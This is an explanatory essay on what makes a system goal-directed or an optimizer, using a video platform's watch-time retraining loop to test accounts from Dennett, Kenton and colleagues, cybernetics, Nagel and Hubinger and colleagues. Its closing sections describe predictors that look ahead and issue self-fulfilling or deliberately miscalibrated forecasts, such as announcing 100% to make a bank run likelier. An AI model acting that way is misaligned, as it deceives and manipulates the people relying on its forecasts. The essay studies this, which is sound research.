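The calculation favoured a device by hundreds of millions to one when the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, and an agent by about 940 to one when it went straight to the magenta balloon. The triangle didn't have to be efficient to look like an agent. On one path to the blue balloon, it took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, and the odds still favoured an agent by nearly 100,000 to one.

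The result can depend heavily on which kinds of agents we consider. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned away and went to a different one. If agents could have only one fixed goal, a device was the better explanation by about a trillion to one, but if they could change goals, an agent was better by hundreds of trillions to one.

We can do a small version of this calculation for the watch-time loop. Suppose that predictions are whole numbers from 0 to 63 and the loop starts at 52, so the next five predictions are 36, 28, 24, 22 and 21. We compare one device, the update rule, with one agent, which wants visitors to watch for 20 minutes and knows how they respond. The device gets all five predictions right, while the agent gets none right because it should predict 20 every time. If we allow for mistakes as Orseau and colleagues do, and spread them evenly over the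 other 63 values, the odds favor the device by 63⁵ to one, or nearly a billion to one.

If this agent is replaced with one that wants accurate predictions but never learns that they affect visitors, the new agent also gets all five right, so the probability of an agent stays at exactly 1/2 however long the loop runs. Orseau and colleagues say Dennett's thermostat is "on the knife edge" for a similar reason. The rule "If the room is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room close to the chosen temperature".

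The third example, after the thermostat and a falling stone, is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its policy network can play at a high level without looking ahead. Describing the network mechanically means listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, while its goal of winning at Go is easy to state. A commercial recommendation model also has many weights, so attributing a goal to it might help an outsider predict its behavior. But the useful goal would probably be accuracy or clicks, and the procedure that produced the weights might still be short enough to make the goal unnecessary.

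This method can also favour agents only to a limited extent if it considers every device that a computer program could describe and gives shorter programs more weight. One such device contains a planner and a goal. It behaves exactly like the agent, and its only disadvantage is the extra length of the planner.

### Changing what predictions do

A system can also produce a good result by accident. A rock that happens to fit a pipe is ideal for blocking the water, but nobody would call it an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The rock doesn't meet this definition because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

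The main example in "Discovering Agents" is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and ice sends the mouse the wrong way a quarter of the time. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it starts going left. It would also change direction if the ice usually sent it the wrong way.

We can do similar experiments on the watch-time loop. First, suppose the platform starts displaying all videos equally prominently, so predictions no longer affect watch time. The loop's prediction moves from 20 to 10 in one round and stays there, so the loop doesn't act to keep its prediction at 20.

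This is weaker evidence about whether the loop has the goal of getting visitors to *watch* for 20 minutes, because no prediction could now achieve that, and even an agent with that goal would fail. A fairer test halves the influence of predictions, so that each predicted minute adds a quarter of a minute of watching. The platform could then keep visitors watching for 20 minutes by predicting 40. Instead, the loop lowers its prediction from 20 to 15, then 13.75, and on toward 13.3.

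Next, suppose we leave the mean watch time as it was but make the variance equal to the prediction. As the earlier risk calculation showed, error is then lowest at a prediction of 18. A system that used its effects on visitors to reduce error would move to 18, but the loop stays at 20.

The earlier run from 0 under this variance rule also ended at 20, although its log included weeks with low predictions and low variance. This counts against a possible objection that the loop could not have detected the change. The objection relies on the fact that, if the variance was always 20 before, last week's data look the same as they did then when the prediction is 20.

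| Change | Where the loop settles | Prediction that gives 20 minutes of watching | Prediction with the lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with constant variance | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Predictions have no effect | 10 | None | 10 |
| Predictions have half the effect | 13.3 | 40 | 13.3 |
| Variance equals the prediction | 20 | 20 | 18 |

Both goals fit the undisturbed loop perfectly, but the interventions rule out each one as a complete account of where the loop goes. A goal of fitting last week's data is consistent with every row, though it only restates the update rule.

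### What the causal test concludes

The formal test by Kenton and colleagues distinguishes a variable from its mechanism, which is the rule for how it depends on other variables. The test labels V as a decision and W as the "utility" that V serves if two conditions hold:

- V's mechanism changes in response to a change in W's mechanism, even when W no longer affects any other variable.
- V's mechanism stops responding in this way when V no longer affects any other variable.

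The first condition separates ends from means. The mouse cares about the ice only because its position determines whether it gets the cheese. The second condition excludes responses unrelated to the consequences of V.

Suppose our model of the watch-time loop has only two variables, the prediction and the watch time. If visitors behave differently, the loop settles at a different prediction. But if we cut the link from predictions to watch time, and then improve the video so that visitors watch for 12 minutes instead of 10, the prediction still rises from 10 to 12, although it no longer affects anything in the model. The loop was responding to watch time as data and not as a consequence of its predictions, so it does not count as an agent under this test.

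The result changes if we add a third variable, the error that the fitting code is written to reduce. If we add a penalty of 0.25 on large predictions to this error, the loop settles at 13.3 instead of 20. If the prediction affected neither the error nor the watch time, every prediction would give the same error, and changing the error formula would not change the prediction. Both conditions now hold, so under the test the prediction counts as a decision and the error as its utility.

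Kenton and colleagues accept that their labels depend on which variables a model includes. Whether there is an agent in the loop depends on this choice, but 20 minutes of watching is not the goal in either model. In the three-variable model, the prediction stops responding to watch time once watch time no longer affects the error, so watch time is only a means.

Calling the loop an agent that pursues low error can also mislead. Responding to one change is enough to pass the test, so it doesn't matter that the loop ignores the change in variance. But Kenton and colleagues' proof that their labels are correct assumes that agents always choose the best available policy. The loop violates this assumption when it stays at 20 instead of moving to 18.

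This matters for one of their own examples. Everitt and colleagues suggested in 2021 that a recommendation system should aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers often fit such a model to past user data, so if people reacted differently to recommendations, the data would change, then the model, and then the recommendations. They say we can interpret this as goal-directed influence on users.

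The watch-time loop is a reason to be cautious about that interpretation. It also adapts to people's reactions and influences them, but it doesn't choose predictions for the sake of that influence. So adaptation isn't sufficient for goal-directed influence, though it may be necessary.

### Is the training process the agent?

Kenton and colleagues argue that the process that creates a system can be an agent even when the finished system isn't. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat will keep switching the cooler on when the room is cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a policy learned by trial and error usually isn't an agent once its developers have frozen it, although the training process is.

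Between rounds of retraining, the video platform's model is just a stored number. If predictions stop affecting visitors, a stored prediction of 20 stays at 20 until retraining changes it to 10, so the deployed model is not an agent. If we treat the training process as the agent instead, the loop could pass the test for agency, depending on which variables we include. This choice doesn't change the results of the interventions, which already included retraining.

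It might help to describe a larger system as having a different goal. Suppose the platform's managers want visitors to watch for 20 minutes and tell an engineer to adjust the penalty whenever the average drifts away from that. When the influence of predictions halves, the engineer changes the penalty from 0 to −0.5, the prediction settles at 40, and visitors again watch for 20 minutes. It now helps to describe the system as having a goal of 20 minutes, because we can use that goal to predict what will happen after changes that the update rule alone doesn't cover, although the goal comes from the managers.

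### Goal-directedness as a number

Kenton and colleagues give a yes-or-no answer, while MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score. They model agents pursuing a given goal at every level of competence, each behaving as randomly as its level allows. The score is how much better the best-fitting agent predicts the system's behaviour than a random guess would. A mouse choosing between left and right scores 1 bit if it always goes toward the cheese, and 0.28 bits if it does so 80% of the time.

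The score is zero for any goal that the system can't affect. It is highest if the system always takes the one action that is best for the goal. With 64 possible predictions and constant variance, the settled loop scores the maximum of 6 bits both for keeping the mean watch time at 20 minutes and for minimizing performative risk, because 20 is the best prediction for both goals.

The two goals again score differently under interventions. If predictions have no effect, 20 minutes of watching scores zero, while performative risk still scores 6 bits. If the variance equals the prediction, the score for performative risk falls to about 3 bits. The best-fitting agent then aims for 18 but misses often enough to predict 20 about 12% of the time.

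MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the circumstances in which someone has observed the system. A goal that fits the system's behavior in those circumstances may not fit its behavior in others. They suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might reveal which goals are spurious.

Searching for the goal that fits best doesn't solve this problem. MacDermott and colleagues studied agents that had to reach a target area in a grid while avoiding a cliff. As they enlarged the target, the score for the real goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because an easy goal gives less evidence of deliberate pursuit. But the score for the best-fitting goal stayed between about 32 and 35, because the agents went to the nearest part of the target, so a narrower goal than their real one explained their behaviour better.

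Searching over goals for watch time would also bring back the problem of choosing rankings after the outcome, since any settled loop would get a perfect score for wherever it ended up. Any fully predictable system likewise gets the maximum score for the goal of producing its own outputs, so MacDermott and colleagues try to exclude trivial goals by leaving the system's own actions out of the goal. This hardly helps here, because each prediction leads to a different mean watch time, so a goal for watch time can still reward a particular prediction.

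*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems with this measure, as well as problems with methods of searching for goals inside a system. It concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and proposes studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations. Dennett is more moderate. He says we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective matter.

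The watch-time loop fits Dennett's position better. Its score for a goal ranges from 0 to 6 bits, depending on which goal and circumstances we choose. But when predictions lose half their influence, the loop settles at 13.3 minutes whatever stance we take, so anyone who expected it to keep watch time at 20 minutes is wrong.

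## Must an optimizer represent its goal or look ahead?

By design, the intentional stance ignores how a system works inside. Other accounts of goals depend on those inner workings, but they disagree about what a system needs in order to have a goal. Some require only a mechanism that corrects errors, while others require the system to store its goal and search for a way to reach it. They also disagree about whether a system needs foresight, which means choosing an output by taking into account what it will cause.

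### Purpose as error correction

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to define purpose in a way that applied to both machines and animals. Their essay helped found cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces it to wartime work on a device meant to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device wasn't a success, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of feedback.

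The essay first divides behaviour into active, where the object itself supplies the energy, and passive, where the energy comes from outside, as when someone throws a stone. It then calls active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", meaning a final condition in which the object has a definite relation, in space or time, to something else. A torpedo that steers toward its target is purposeful in this sense, but a clock is not, because its orderly movement isn't directed toward any final condition.

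Some purposeful behaviour uses negative feedback, which means that the gap between the object's present state and the goal controls what the object does next. A snake striking at a frog doesn't use it, because the strike is over before nerve signals could correct it. (Rosenblueth and his colleagues also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which fits badly with their own snake.)

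"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classifies behaviour as purposeful or not before dividing feedback behaviour into predictive and non-predictive kinds. A cat runs toward the place where a mouse is going to be, while an amoeba follows the source of a stimulus without extrapolating the source's path. A bloodhound on a trail doesn't predict either. All three behave purposefully, so on this account purposeful behaviour doesn't require foresight.

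The watch-time loop also qualifies if its goal is for the prediction to match the watch time, since each round changes the prediction by exactly the gap between the two. But although the loop retrains a predictive model, its behaviour is non-predictive in the 1943 paper's sense, like the amoeba's. Each round sets the prediction to last week's watch time, without accounting for how the new prediction will change the watch time.

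Feedback can also fail. A machine that turns too far while following a moving light gets a stronger signal to turn back, and it may then overshoot by more and more until it misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this to patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hands swing more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. The earlier loop, in which each predicted minute reduces watching by 1.2 minutes, has the same fault. On their account, the loop still has the purpose of matching the watch time even though it fails to do so, so a system can have a purpose without having an attractor.

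Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that these definitions are too broad. They count any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour, so a motionless object "behaves" whenever things around it move. He also complained that they call the relation that makes up a goal a "correlation" without defining the term. In the ordinary sense, two things are correlated if they have some mutual relation, and everything ends up in some relation to something else. Finally, he did not see how to identify the goal of a lifeless object without referring to human purposes.

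The still object is a weak example, because it supplies no energy and so isn't active. The complaint about goals is harder to answer. The loop's final condition could be a watch time of 20 minutes or a match between the prediction and the watch time. Both are equally definite, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in their essay. They asked readers to imagine a car following a man along a road to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if sensors and mechanical controls were steering it instead of a driver. The comparison is persuasive as long as we watch a single chase. But if the man hid in a building, a driver might wait outside, while a mechanism that had lost its signal might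 drive on.

They also complained that Taylor hadn't said what he thought purpose was. He did so in a rejoinder, printed with his criticism and their reply in the October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science*. In his view, purposeful behaviour requires a desire for something in the future and a belief that the behaviour will help bring it about. The belief can be tacit, like that of someone who sits on a chair without wondering whether it will hold. The watch-time loop has no purpose by this standard, because nothing in it concerns the future.

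### Persistence and the marble in a bowl

The philosopher Ernest Nagel kept the cybernetic approach but looked for clearer signs of a goal. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, explains the two main ones. A system is plastic if it can reach the goal by different paths and from different starting points. It is persistent if it adjusts internally to stay on course when something disturbs it. Nagel's example is the water in human blood. If its concentration moves far from 90%, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it, until the concentration is back near 90%.

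These conditions closely resemble Flint's, since plasticity requires a large basin of attraction and persistence requires recovery from perturbations. A marble in a bowl meets both. Flint accepts such systems, but Nagel thought a concept of goal-directedness that covered nearly every process would be superfluous, so he also required that the variables governing the system be independent of one another.

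Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, tries several versions of this requirement and finds that none of them works:

- If at least two independent variables must affect the system, a simple pendulum fails. But a pendulum that hangs from a rubber band passes, because the temperature changes the band's length.
- If at least two independent forces must restore the goal state, the rubber-band pendulum fails too. But a pendulum with a steel bob passes if there is a magnet underneath, because gravity and the magnet both pull it back.
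- If the restoring forces must also be coordinated, the magnetic pendulum fails. But so does the control of water in the blood, because the kidneys and muscles each respond to the blood and not to each other.

Nagel later proposed that the balance between disturbances and corrections must come from the way the system is organized, not just from the laws of nature. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates a steam engine's speed. With the governor disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. Bedau answers that the marble also passes this test, because it no longer returns to the middle if the bowl shatters.

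The watch-time loop passes Nagel's final test the same way the governor does. With retraining off, any stored prediction is compatible with any video quality, but with retraining on, the prediction settles at twice the unaided watch time. The marble also passes, so passing the test doesn't tell us much.

Nagel's approach also has trouble with faults. If the platform's log always leaves out part of each visit, we would have to say that the loop has a new goal, when we might want to say that it is failing to reach its old one. Bedau makes the same point about malfunctioning systems in general. He also denies that our interest in an outcome can make it a goal, since a marble doesn't gain a goal when someone cares where it ends up. He concludes that a purely descriptive account can't work because goals involve value.

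Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, describe goals as temporary attractors but also require the system to start an action in relation to the goal, adjust it along the way, and stop for a suitable reason, such as registering success or giving up. The watch-time loop meets only the adjustment condition, because a weekly schedule starts every round and the platform keeps retraining after the prediction reaches 20.

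### Is the goal written down anywhere?

The biologist Ernst Mayr thought that a biological process has a goal if an evolved program, mainly in the organism's DNA, guides it to an endpoint and so encodes that endpoint. In his view, negative feedback can make the process more precise but doesn't give it a goal. Nagel objected that the knee reflex also follows a program but has no goal, and that we judge an organism's goals without being able to observe its program. Okasha finds the second objection unconvincing, because how we recognize a goal is a different question from what it is to have one.

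*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, gives a definition of this type that has been influential in AI safety. A system is an optimizer if it internally searches through options, such as outputs, plans or policies, for ones that score highly on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. A bottle cap doesn't search for anything, so it isn't an optimizer, even if its designers searched for a good shape. The ball in the valley and the tree also fail this test, though both pass Flint's.

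Under this definition, we don't need to choose a ranking of outcomes, because the system already contains one. This removes much of the freedom that caused trouble for Yudkowsky's measure. Knowing the system's ranking may also help us predict what it will do in new circumstances, when its past behaviour is a poor guide.

A commenter on Flint's essay likewise wanted to define optimization by the computation a system does, not by its outcomes. Flipping an AI's off switch is a tiny physical change that stops it from optimizing, so the commenter argued that we can't usefully measure the size of a perturbation unless we already know which part of the system does the optimizing. The commenter tentatively defined an optimizer as something that uses abstractions to plan toward a goal, but conceded that the definition would probably have to be broader, since it excludes evolution. Another commenter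 saw the limited role of search and inner objectives in Flint's approach as an advantage.

It isn't always clear what counts as a search. Suppose the platform's last prediction was 0 and the mean watch time in the log is 10. Gradient descent on the squared error over the log, with a step size of 0.1, would move the prediction from 0 to 2, then to 3.6, and so on until it was close to 10. This is a search with a represented objective, and the platform doesn't have to deploy any of the intermediate values.

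However, a simpler program could add up the watch times and divide by the number of visits. It would also return 10, without trying any other value or storing a formula for the error. Under a strict reading of the definition, the first program is an optimizer and the second is not, although swapping them would not change any of the platform's predictions. Models with many weights usually have no such shortcut, so a realistic fitting step is a search.

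The loop as a whole doesn't search in this sense. The platform deploys predictions of 10, 15 and 17.5 in turn, but it doesn't compare their results and keep the best one. Its code contains no score for watch time or performative risk. To search across rounds, the platform would have to deploy many predictions and keep the one with the lowest performative risk. In the earlier case where the variance equals the prediction, it would then choose 18 instead of 20.

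### Selection and control

Abram Demski's 2019 essay *Selection vs Control* distinguishes two kinds of process that people call optimization. A selection process can examine many options and discard most of them before settling on one. A control process gets no second attempts, because each action takes effect immediately and the next must start from its result. Thermostats and guided missiles are controllers. The kind of search that Hubinger and his colleagues describe is selection.

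The retraining loop and a planning program both combine selection and control. The loop has selection inside each fitting step and control from one round to the next, while the planning program selects a plan and then carries it out. The important difference is how they score their options. The planning program scores an action by what its model of the world implies the action would cause, while the loop's fitting code scores a prediction by how well it matches existing data. So a system can search with a represented objective and still have no foresight. A thermostat has a stored goal, the temperature on its dial, but neither searches nor looks ahead.

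Natural selection tries many variants without storing a goal or a score. In *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, Butterfield (2012) discusses George Ellis's distinction between feedback control and adaptive selection. Feedback control reduces the difference between a system's actual state and a desired one. Adaptive selection has no internal goal chosen in advance, but some variants still do better than others in their environment.

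Butterfield represents these ideas with two operations. "Conforming" moves everything into the desired state, while "culling" eliminates everything that is not in it. In his toy model of natural selection, the environment determines which state survives. After each round of culling, the survivors stay as they are, and new individuals in random states replace the rest.

Suppose one new individual in eight starts in the favoured state. The expected share of the population in that state is then 12.5% before the first culling, 74% before the tenth and 93% before the twentieth. The population moves steadily toward the favoured state even though no individual changes. Real evolution is less orderly because environments change, partly in response to the organisms in them.

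Okasha says that accepting Darwinism means rejecting the idea that evolution itself is goal-directed, although the organisms it produces can be. Hubinger and his colleagues compare evolution to AI training and describe evolution as selecting organisms for reproductive fitness. This fits awkwardly with their own definition of an optimizer, because nothing in nature stores a measure of fitness and uses it to compare organisms.

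The table applies each view to a thermostat, natural selection, the retraining loop and a planning program, assuming the platform fits its model by gradient descent.

| System | Negative feedback toward a goal | Persistent and plastic | Search with a represented objective | Selection or control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | No | Control |
| Natural selection | No | In a fixed environment | No | Selection |
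| Retraining loop, one fitting step | Yes | Yes | Yes | Selection |
| Retraining loop, across rounds | Yes | Yes | No | Control |
| Planning program | Only if it checks its progress | Only if it checks its progress | Yes | Both |

Across rounds, the retraining loop gets the same answers as the thermostat. The planning program is the only system in the table with foresight, but it isn't always the most robust. If it works out a route once and then follows it without adjusting it, a small push at the start may make it miss its destination, as with the striking snake.

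### Does good regulation require a model?

These distinctions would matter less if every system that controls something well had to contain a model of it. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed this in their 1970 paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. If their title is right, even a thermostat must represent its surroundings in some way.

Their theorem is about regulators that minimize the entropy of the outcome, making it as predictable as possible. In the version given in *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), an optimal regulator that is as simple as possible must be a homomorphic image of the system it regulates. Here this means that the system's state determines what the regulator does, so the regulator's actions are a copy of the system's states, possibly with some detail missing.

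The proof first shows that an optimal regulator never lets the same state of the system lead to different outcomes. If a state sometimes led to one outcome and sometimes to another, the regulator could lower the entropy by always producing whichever of the two is already more common overall. An optimal regulator might still alternate between two actions that have the same outcome, but this would be needlessly complex, so the simplest optimal regulator has exactly one action for each state.

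For example, suppose a platform has three equally common videos, which visitors would watch for 8, 10 and 12 minutes if predictions had no effect. Each predicted minute still adds half a minute of watching. To make watch time the same for every video, the platform could predict 24, 20 and 16 minutes, and visitors would watch each video for 20 minutes. The entropy of the watch time is then zero, and the prediction depends only on the video, as the theorem requires.

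Retraining settles at predictions of 16, 20 and 24 instead. Watch times are then also 16, 20 and 24 minutes, so their entropy is about 1.6 bits, and the loop is a poor regulator of watch time. But it is an optimal regulator of the gap between prediction and watch time, which is zero for all three videos. Its predictions are an exact copy of the videos' quality in either case, so we can't tell what a system regulates from the fact that it is a "model" in this sense.

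The theorem proves less than the title of the original paper suggests. It covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. If the first platform also changed the colour of its web page at random, it would regulate watch time just as well, but the video would no longer determine everything the platform did. The original theorem also assumes that the regulator knows the complete state of the system. If the platform had only one video, always predicting 20 would be enough, and the "model" would be a single fixed number.

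Researchers in artificial life have also built many agents that carry out tasks with no apparent internal model. Virgo and his colleagues account for these cases by changing what it means to have a model. They divide the world into an agent and an environment, and an observer chooses a "good set" of combined states. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty subset that the combined system never leaves once inside.

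From this set, the observer can attribute "beliefs" to the agent. When the agent is in a given state, it believes that the environment is in one of the states that occur together with that state in the set. Virgo and his colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when these beliefs are consistent and always imply that the goal is being met. Beliefs are consistent if, when the agent acts and receives new information, its next belief never rules out anything that remains possible, though the agent may forget information.

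We can apply this to the watch-time loop by treating the stored prediction as the agent's state and the video's unaided watch time as the environment's. A state is good if the prediction is within 1 minute of the actual watch time. Retraining halves the gap every round, so a loop that starts in a good state stays in one. A prediction of 18 minutes then corresponds to a belief that visitors would watch for 8 to 10 minutes unaided.

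Suppose the true unaided time is 10 minutes. After a prediction of 18, visitors watch for 19 minutes, so the next prediction is 19, which corresponds to a belief that the unaided time is between 8.5 and 10.5. Someone who knew how visitors respond could have worked out from the same two numbers that it was exactly 10. Under the theorem, we can say the loop has a correct model of its visitors, but only if we also say that it immediately forgets most of the information in the log. The same few lines of code also fit the description from the intentional stance, in which we had to give the loop a false belief that visitors ignore predictions.

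Virgo and colleagues accept that some of these models are trivial. A doorstop, for example, does its job by being there, and it has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. At the other extreme is a detective, who eliminates suspects as evidence comes in and whose beliefs reflect real knowledge of the case. The watch-time loop is somewhere between them, because the belief attributed to it changes with the data. Unlike Conant and Ashby, Virgo and colleagues don't conclude that engineers must build a model to build a good regulator.

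Their definition of regulation is also weaker than Flint's definition of an optimizing system, because it doesn't require the system to return to the good set from outside. Even a bottle cap is a good regulator if the good states are those with all the water in the bottle. An attracting set in Milnor's sense always meets the definition, since the update rule maps it onto itself. So every converging process "has a model" once we split it into an agent and an environment and declare its attractor good.

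The observer's choice of goal can also make the loop's model trivial. Suppose we call watch times between 19 and 21 minutes good and consider only a video that visitors would watch for 10 minutes without help. The loop then stays in the good set from any prediction between 18 and 22. The belief we attribute to it is always that visitors would watch for 10 minutes without help, and nothing in the log changes that belief. The loop is a good regulator of watch time, but only because we chose that goal and left out the videos for which it would fail.

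## What changes when a predictor or its training looks ahead?

Retraining doesn't look ahead, because it fits each prediction to data that already exist. A predictor could look ahead, and a training process can do so even if the predictor doesn't, by keeping the models that did well after deployment. Either kind of lookahead can change where a loop ends up and how honest its predictions are.

### Two self-fulfilling forecasts for one bank

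Suppose a newspaper publishes a forecast p of the chance that a bank will fail, and worried readers withdraw their money, which makes the actual chance 3p² − 2p³. This is the same curve as in the click-share example, so a forecast of 0, 1/2 or 1 would be correct. If the newspaper keeps replacing its forecast with the chance of failure that the last one produced, the forecasts again approach 1 if they start at 0.6 and 0 if they start at 0.4, so the starting forecast determines whether the bank survives.

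A forecaster with foresight could work out the curve and publish 0 or 1 immediately. But accuracy alone gives no reason to choose one over the other, since both have an expected squared error of zero. The choice might depend on something nobody had thought about, such as the order in which a program checks possible forecasts.

A small change to the scoring could also settle it. Suppose the newspaper gives the forecaster an extra point whenever the bank fails. A forecaster without influence would publish the same number as before, because its forecast wouldn't affect whether it got the point. A forecaster that could influence the bank and wanted the highest score would publish 1.

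Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2019 that self-confirming predictions can be arbitrarily bad, because a prediction can match the outcome it produces however harmful that outcome is. According to *Predicting perverse donors*, an AI that only predicts can't act directly, but its predictions might lead people to do things they would never otherwise have considered. Whether this would happen depends on how strongly such predictions confirm themselves, compared with ordinary ones, and on whether the AI could explore widely enough to find them. Repeated updating reaches only the predictions along its path, so looking ahead could make a large difference to whether the AI finds them.

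### The Predict-O-Matic exchange

In 2019, writers on the AI Alignment Forum discussed the Predict-O-Matic, an imaginary machine from a story by Abram Demski. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John Maxwell (2019) argued that it would not make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. He reasoned that it would learn about itself only in the way it learned about everything else, and that it couldn't know what it was going to predict while it was still working that out. He offered the prize for a good account of what could go wrong.

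Evan Hubinger objected that training favours simple models. If the data contain enough information about the machine that it has to model itself, he argued, the simplest way to do so is to reuse the machinery that already makes its predictions, which would give it a good idea of its own output. Maxwell replied that a model doesn't automatically know how it works, just as people have brains but still need neuroscience to learn how they work.

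Lukas Finnveden was more concerned about the training data. If the machine's predictions affected the outcomes that developers used to train it, training would favour any model that happened to find fixed points, because its predictions would come true. He agreed that this probably wouldn't happen if the developers trained the model only on data it couldn't affect and then froze it.

Demski thought the line between searching for a fixed point and arriving at one by chance was blurry. He imagined someone who often asks the machine what they will do and then tends to do it. Each prediction makes the person's behaviour slightly more regular, and the machine settles on the predictions that work best as suggestions. The learning algorithm doesn't search for this result, but Demski describes the machine and the person as together implementing an optimization.

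Demski added that a predictor might anticipate this process, at least partly, and "jump ahead". In the bank example, a forecaster that starts at 0.6 could foresee the following forecasts of 0.65, 0.72, 0.80, 0.90, 0.97 and 0.998, and publish 1 today. The convergence then happens inside the predictor instead of in the world. He cautioned that this is a haphazard process with much weaker guarantees than a deliberate search for fixed points.

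Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, describes more ways to reach a fixed point. In the simplest, the operators keep asking the same question. If the machine knows the last answer and can predict how people will respond to it, its answers may keep changing until they settle on one. The machine doesn't need to know that the last answer was its own. Two machines without self-knowledge could also reach a fixed point if each received the other's predictions.

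A fixed point can also result when the machine believes that some predictor is always right. Suppose the machine forecasts by writing a story about the future and revising the parts that don't fit together. If the story includes a perfectly reliable predictor whose forecast turns out to be false, the machine changes that forecast. This changes how people in the story behave, so the forecast may need another revision, and the process stops when the forecast matches their behavior. Maxwell conceded in the comments that this might not always work, because making one part of the story more plausible can make another less so.

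These are thought experiments, but the bank example shows that their basic mechanism doesn't require self-awareness. The newspaper's rule reaches a self-fulfilling forecast using only the bank's most recent probability of failure. As a remedy, Maxwell suggested asking what would happen if everybody ignored the prediction, an idea that later proposals also use.

### Why an honest forecast may not score best

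A scoring rule awards points based on the probability a forecaster announces and what then happens. It is strictly proper if announcing the true probability always gives a higher expected score than announcing anything else. Squared error, counted as a penalty, is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score used to train large language models.

This guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when it does. The paper treats a forecast p as honest if f(p) = p, where f(p) is the chance of the event after the forecaster announces p.

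Suppose a forecast of p makes the true chance f(p) = 0.7 + 0.25(p − 0.7), so each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the true chance by a quarter of a point. The only honest forecast is 70%, and its expected squared error is 0.21. If the forecaster announces 80% instead, the true chance rises to 72.5%, and the expected error falls to 0.205. As in the earlier coin example, the dishonest forecast has a lower expected error than the honest one.

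We can see why this happens from a general formula for scoring rules. If a forecaster announces p and the true chance is q, the expected score under any proper rule is G(p) + g(p)(q − p), where G is a curve that bends upward and g is its slope. Replacing q with f(p) and differentiating shows how the score changes as the forecast rises:

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)f′(p)

The term g′(p)(f(p) − p) is the gain from moving the forecast toward the true probability, and g(p)f′(p) is the gain from changing the true probability itself. When the forecast equals the true probability, the first term is zero, but the second usually isn't. For squared error, g(p) is 2p − 1, so at 70%, with f′(p) = 0.25, the remaining gain is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, and the forecaster can improve its score by forecasting slightly more than 70%.

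Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f is a smooth curve drawn at random from a suitable distribution, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it is at the edge of the possible range. The bank with the curve 3p² − 2p³ is unusual because its best forecasts, 0 and 1, are both honest.

They give their own example of a bank run, in which the chance of a run after a forecast of p is p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). The table shows the expected squared error for some forecasts.

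| Forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Repeated updating leads to 10% from any start below 60%, and to 90% from any start above it. A forecaster that takes its influence into account and minimizes squared error would instead announce 100%, which would make a run more likely than any honest forecast would. Squared error is symmetric between a run and no run, so the forecaster's preference for a run comes entirely from how readers respond. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that attempts to make the world more predictable can be very dangerous even if they don't end in a self-fulfilling prophecy.

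When f is a straight line and forecasts are scored by squared error, the best forecast is wrong by the slope of the line times the forecast's distance from 50%, unless that forecast is 0% or 100%. In the example with a forecast of 80%, the error is 0.25 × 30, or 7.5 percentage points. With a slope of 0.5, the error can reach 25 points. With steeper slopes, the largest possible error is smaller because the outcome follows the forecast more closely.

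Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with five possible outcomes. They generated 1,000 random linear response rules and found the best-scoring forecast for 948, stopping the other searches because they took too long. The average Euclidean distance between the announced and actual probabilities was 0.10, and it was above 0.138 for a quarter of the rules. Because these response rules are artificial, we can't use the results to estimate how dishonest a real forecaster would be, but they show that large errors don't require a carefully chosen example.

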